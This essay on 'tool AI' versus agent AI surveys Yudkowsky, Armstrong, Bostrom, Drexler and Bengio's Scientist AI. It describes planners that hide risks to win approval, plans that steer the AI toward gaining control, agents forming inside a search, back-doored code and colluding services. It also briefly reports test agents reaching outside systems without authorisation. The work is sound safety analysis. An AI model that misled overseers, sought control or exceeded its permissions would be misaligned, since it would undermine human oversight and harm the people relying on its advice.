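In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky lists four things that Karnofsky's short program takes for granted: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to find good plans without trying every possible one, and a way to explain the result. He calls these parts "magical", meaning that nobody has yet described how they work.

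No planner can examine every plan for a hospital, so it returns a good one that its search method happens to find easily. The plan therefore depends on the search method as well as the request, and the user doesn't know the method.

Explaining the result can be just as hard. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. In Yudkowsky's other example, a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, and people can't verify for themselves that the protein would fold as the planner predicts. Folding is now easier to check, because programs predict it well for many proteins and a laboratory can make the protein and measure it. But finding out whether the protein cures cancer without harming the patient still takes clinical trials.

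The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes the same difficulty for plans in *Tools versus agents* (2012). A realistic plan would consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician. Each step looks harmless, so the reviewer has to rely on the planner's summary of where they all lead. Armstrong concludes that writing a good summary is nearly the whole problem. People can't choose the best summary from a list either, because they don't know what the summaries describe.

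A planner can do this kind of harm without aims of its own. The hospital's planner might have no data on what happens to patients who leave the list.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that human review is useless, but he wrote that he hadn't made much progress in working out exactly how much safety a person's approval adds.

### Reports that win approval

A developer could require the planner to produce plans that people understand. The planner then has to score explanations by their effect on the reader, which Yudkowsky thinks creates new problems. He repeats the commenter Viliam_Bur's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner answers that the patient will certainly die soon. This drives the patient to suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true.

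That planner's score rewards accurate predictions. If the score instead rewards only good outcomes, the planner may report something false that leads people to act in ways that score highly. If the score measures how happy people are, plans that persuade them to take drugs score highly.

Armstrong considers plans that people can stop partway through. If a plan begins with a series of murders, they will stop after the first one or two. A planner that predicts this won't propose the plan, because it would fail. This is an advantage over an agent that carries out its own plans. But for the same reason, the planner favours plans whose harm appears only when it is too late to stop, or so attractive that nobody wants to stop.

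Whether a planner gains anything by misleading people depends on what its score measures. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) distinguishes advice optimised for its actual results from advice optimised for the results it would have if someone followed it. Let *V* be the value of a plan once people carry it out, and *p* the probability that they accept it after reading the planner's report. If a rejected plan is worth nothing, the report's score is *p* × *V* under the first method and *V* under the second. The numbers below are invented.

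| Report | Value if followed (*V*) | Chance of acceptance (*p*) | Score by results (*p* × *V*) | Score if followed (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, with its risks | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Plan A, without its risks | 10 | 90% | 9 | 10 |
| Plan B, with its risks | 7 | 80% | 5.6 | 7 |

Scoring by results selects the report that hides the risks of plan A. Under the other method, both reports of plan A get 10, so the planner's score is the same whether or not it discloses the risks, and the developer has to require disclosure separately. Drexler suggests that the planner offer several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks. He acknowledges that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

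Today's language models don't clearly use either method. Developers usually tune them in the last stages of training to produce answers that people prefer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that this tends to make the models more sycophantic than truthful. A model trained this way could learn to leave out unwelcome risks even if it had no goals involving the hospital.

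### "Tools want to become agents"

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2014 with *Tools want to become agents*, a short post that grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey. The argument has five steps:

1. A user asks an AI for the best plan to reach some goal.
2. The plan must be realistic, so it can use only resources that the user controls, such as money, energy and influence.
3. The best plans use these resources most effectively.
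4. The AI is itself one of the resources, and it is uniquely good at what it does.
5. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal.

This plan gets better as the AI becomes more intelligent. It needn't be explicit, because a complicated plan might turn the AI into an agent as a side effect, or copy its software into one. It might also lead people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice. Armstrong had already argued in 2012 that almost any plan works better if the AI oversees it, so a search will favour plans that keep people coming back for advice.

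Armstrong writes that the AI is "motivated" to bring this about "without a hint of agency". "Motivated" overstates his case, because a program can rank a plan highest without wanting anyone to choose it. But the manager still reads the top recommendation and may well accept it.

The fourth step fails for a planner that can't include itself in a plan. None of the inspection robot's 42 commands, for example, would change the planner. A language model that writes free text has no such limit. The third step also leaves out any value the user places on staying in control. If the hospital counts losing control of its operating theatres as a drawback, the recommendation to hand them over may no longer rank first.

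One critic in the post's comments argued that a tool with a limited task and an instruction to stop afterwards would have no use for an agent that never stops. Another commenter replied that even if a planner stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can still create an agent. The commenters did not settle how far the argument applies beyond toy examples.

An open request for control is also the easiest kind to refuse. Growing dependence on a planner is harder to notice, and it can develop even if the planner never recommends it. Google's operators, for example, asked for automatic control on their own initiative.

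### Strong search and hidden agents

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes *oracles*, which only answer questions, from *tools*, which are supposed to have no goal-directed behaviour. He warns that a tool that can search for solutions to very hard problems may find a dangerous solution that nobody intended, or that the search process itself may begin to behave like an agent. For example, a search that has to manage its own work might start planning how to get more computing time.

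Bostrom therefore thinks it may be safer to build an agent on purpose. A designer who gives a system an explicit goal can at least inspect that goal, whereas an agent that forms by accident inside a search has a goal nobody wrote down. But the designer then has to choose a safe goal, which is the problem that building tools was supposed to avoid.

In *Superintelligence 16*, part of an online reading group on the book, one participant doubts that an agent would emerge inside a general-purpose constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. This doubt seems reasonable for a solver whose programmers wrote every step, but less so for a large neural network, because its search methods come from training and nobody has read them.

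The table shows how much each argument assumes about the planner.

| Argument | Does the planner need aims of its own? |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can't see a plan's consequences (Yudkowsky, Armstrong) | No, a gap in its knowledge is enough |
| The report misleads people into accepting the plan (Yudkowsky, Armstrong) | No, if its score or training rewards acceptance |
| The plan gives the planner more control (Armstrong) | No, if it can treat itself as a resource |
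| The planner hides a bid for control that its score gives it no reason to hide | Yes |
| An agent forms inside the search (Bostrom) | Not at first, but the search acquires them |

An outsider can also do harm through a plan by manipulating the planner. If someone plants a false study among the documents an honest planner reads, the planner may recommend a harmful treatment.

All these arguments start from the premise that the planner has no actuators, but the operator may be wrong about that. In 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents under test had reached outside systems without authorisation.

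### When checking is easier than planning

Advice is much safer when people can check a plan without working it out themselves. The clearest case is a formal proof, a list of lines in which each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A short program can check every line without any information about how the planner found the proof, so an invalid line fails the check whether the planner was careless, manipulated or hostile.

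Finding a solution to a Rubik's Cube can be much harder than checking one. Each step allows 18 possible turns, so there are 18²⁰, or about 10²⁵, sequences of 20 turns. Checking whether one of them solves the cube takes only 20 turns. But as Yudkowsky points out using the cube, checking whether it is the *shortest* solution is a different problem. It took researchers about 30 years to prove that some positions need 20 moves and then to write a program that solves every position in at most 20.

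Similarly, a driver with a map can confirm that a route's roads connect and can add up the travel times, but would have to search again to know that no faster route exists. This matters little if the driver only needs a reasonably fast route.

A long computer program is harder to check because its behaviour depends on its input. Even a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Testing a sample works fairly well against honest mistakes, since many of them affect a large share of inputs. But a planner with its own aims could write a program that misbehaves only on one input it has chosen. Bengio and colleagues worry that if people use an untrusted agent to help design safe AI, its code might contain back doors that nobody can detect.

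The reviewer can shift work to the planner by asking for a formal proof along with the program. A small checker could then confirm, for instance, that the program never writes outside a certain folder. This works only for properties that someone can state exactly.

Nobody can state exactly what makes a business strategy good. Its success depends on customers and rivals, who may change their behaviour in response to it, and the results can take years to appear. Even then, the company sees only what happened under the strategy it chose, so it can't easily tell whether another would have done better.

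| Plan | What a reviewer can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every line | Whether the user asked for the right theorem |
| Route | The connections and the travel time | Whether there is a faster route |
| Long program | Its output on the inputs tested | Its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Business strategy | The budget and the facts it cites | How people will respond, and what the alternatives would have achieved |

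The hospital's plan is closest to a business strategy, but the manager can make it easier to judge by trying it in one department for a month and following every patient who leaves the list. The trial would reveal the harm if patients get sicker within the month, but not if a delayed cancer diagnosis becomes apparent a year later.

### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler's main proposal is to avoid using a single planner for a broad goal. In his *comprehensive AI services* model, many systems each perform a limited task, and people combine the results. His example is language translation, a service that could surpass any human translator without becoming dangerous. A translation system can know a great deal about the world while its only task is to translate the text it receives.

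Drexler discusses the example of curing cancer, which earlier writers had used to show how a superintelligent agent might go wrong. An agent with that goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody does biomedical research as one task. Separate systems could develop techniques, model biological processes and compare proposals, while people decide which projects to fund and oversee experiments on patients. Some systems would propose plans, and others would look for flaws in those plans and predict which parts people would object to.

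At the hospital, one service might forecast demand, a second propose timetables and a third look for patients whom a timetable would harm. The third is judged on the problems it finds, so it has no incentive to make the plan look attractive. The second never receives the broad goal of shortening the waiting list, so it has less incentive to recommend taking over the operating theatre bookings.

Drexler accepts that competition will push people to give AI direct control of fast decisions, such as financial trades. But he thinks they can keep control of strategy, where quality matters more than speed, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. He adds that under time pressure, the person could scan the list and choose quickly by instinct. The person would still formally be in charge, but the choice would depend almost entirely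 on what the AI had put on the list. Armstrong doubts that the list would always include good options, since it might contain hundreds of variations on a few terrible plans.

The main objection is that separate services may fail together. If the proposer and the critic run on the same language model, they probably share blind spots. The services could also act together like a single agent. Drexler argues that people can easily disrupt collusion between AI systems, but says the conditions for avoiding such agent-like behaviour need further study. He also concedes that his model reduces the problem of controlling advanced AI but does not solve it, and that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

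Four years after the report, Drexler judged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though large language models had developed very differently from anything he had expected. Companies use AI through many separate products, but one general model often runs behind a large number of them, which weakens the independence that his proposer and critic systems need.

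### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a *Scientist AI*, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. They argue that a system can threaten human control only if it has all three properties of an agent: intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Their design keeps the intelligence, aims to remove the goals, and limits the system's actions to answering questions with probabilities.

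The system has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An *inference machine* then estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories. For a proposed action *a*, the estimated probability of harm is

*P*(harm | *a*) = Σ *P*(theory) × *P*(harm | theory, *a*).

Suppose there are two theories about what happens to patients who leave the hospital's waiting list. Under the first, which has a 70% probability, their doctors soon refer them back and 1% suffer serious harm. Under the second, which has a 30% probability, the tests take months and 20% suffer serious harm. A patient's estimated risk of serious harm is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%. If the limit is 5%, the system rejects the plan, although it would have passed under the more likely theory alone.

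Used in this way, the Scientist AI is a mediator for other planners. It can also consider several readings of a safety rule and reject an action that breaks any plausible one. Bengio and colleagues require this guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so that the other AI can't easily get round it. They therefore abandon the idea that a component simpler than the planner can catch enough bad actions. Anderson's reference monitor could be trusted because it was small enough to analyse, whereas trust in this guardrail would have to rest on how it is trained.

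The most obvious objection to a question-answering system, which its proponents acknowledge, is that it still acts through the people who use its answers. If users ask it for plans, some of the dangers of an agent may return, because choosing the plan most likely to succeed can resemble maximising a reward. A user could also keep asking what an agent would do next and carry out each answer, much as in Tallinn's "master" program. The proponents propose using a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, together with laws and treaties.

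Accurate predictions can also cause harm. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the system predicts that the bank will survive, they leave their money in and it survives. Both predictions would be correct, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

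*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the design by separating the predictor from a *scaffold*, ordinary code that decides what to do with its predictions. When several predictions would each come true if published, the scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving the scaffold a range for the probability of harm instead of a single number. The scaffold could then publish an answer, withhold it or refer the case to someone else, depending on the range's upper bound.

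The predictor's training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. It learns from a fixed set of data that records most statements as claims someone made, so that "a doctor wrote that the treatment works" doesn't count as "the treatment works". Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that this training produces a dangerous predictor:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that *C* is small because training never rewards such coordination. The proof doesn't establish either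 claim, and nobody has measured either number for a real system. The paper also gives requirements for preparing the data but no finished method.

Even if both numbers are small, the result covers only harm from hidden goals that a predictor acquired in training. It doesn't cover harm from prompt injection, deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, or agents that someone builds around the predictor.
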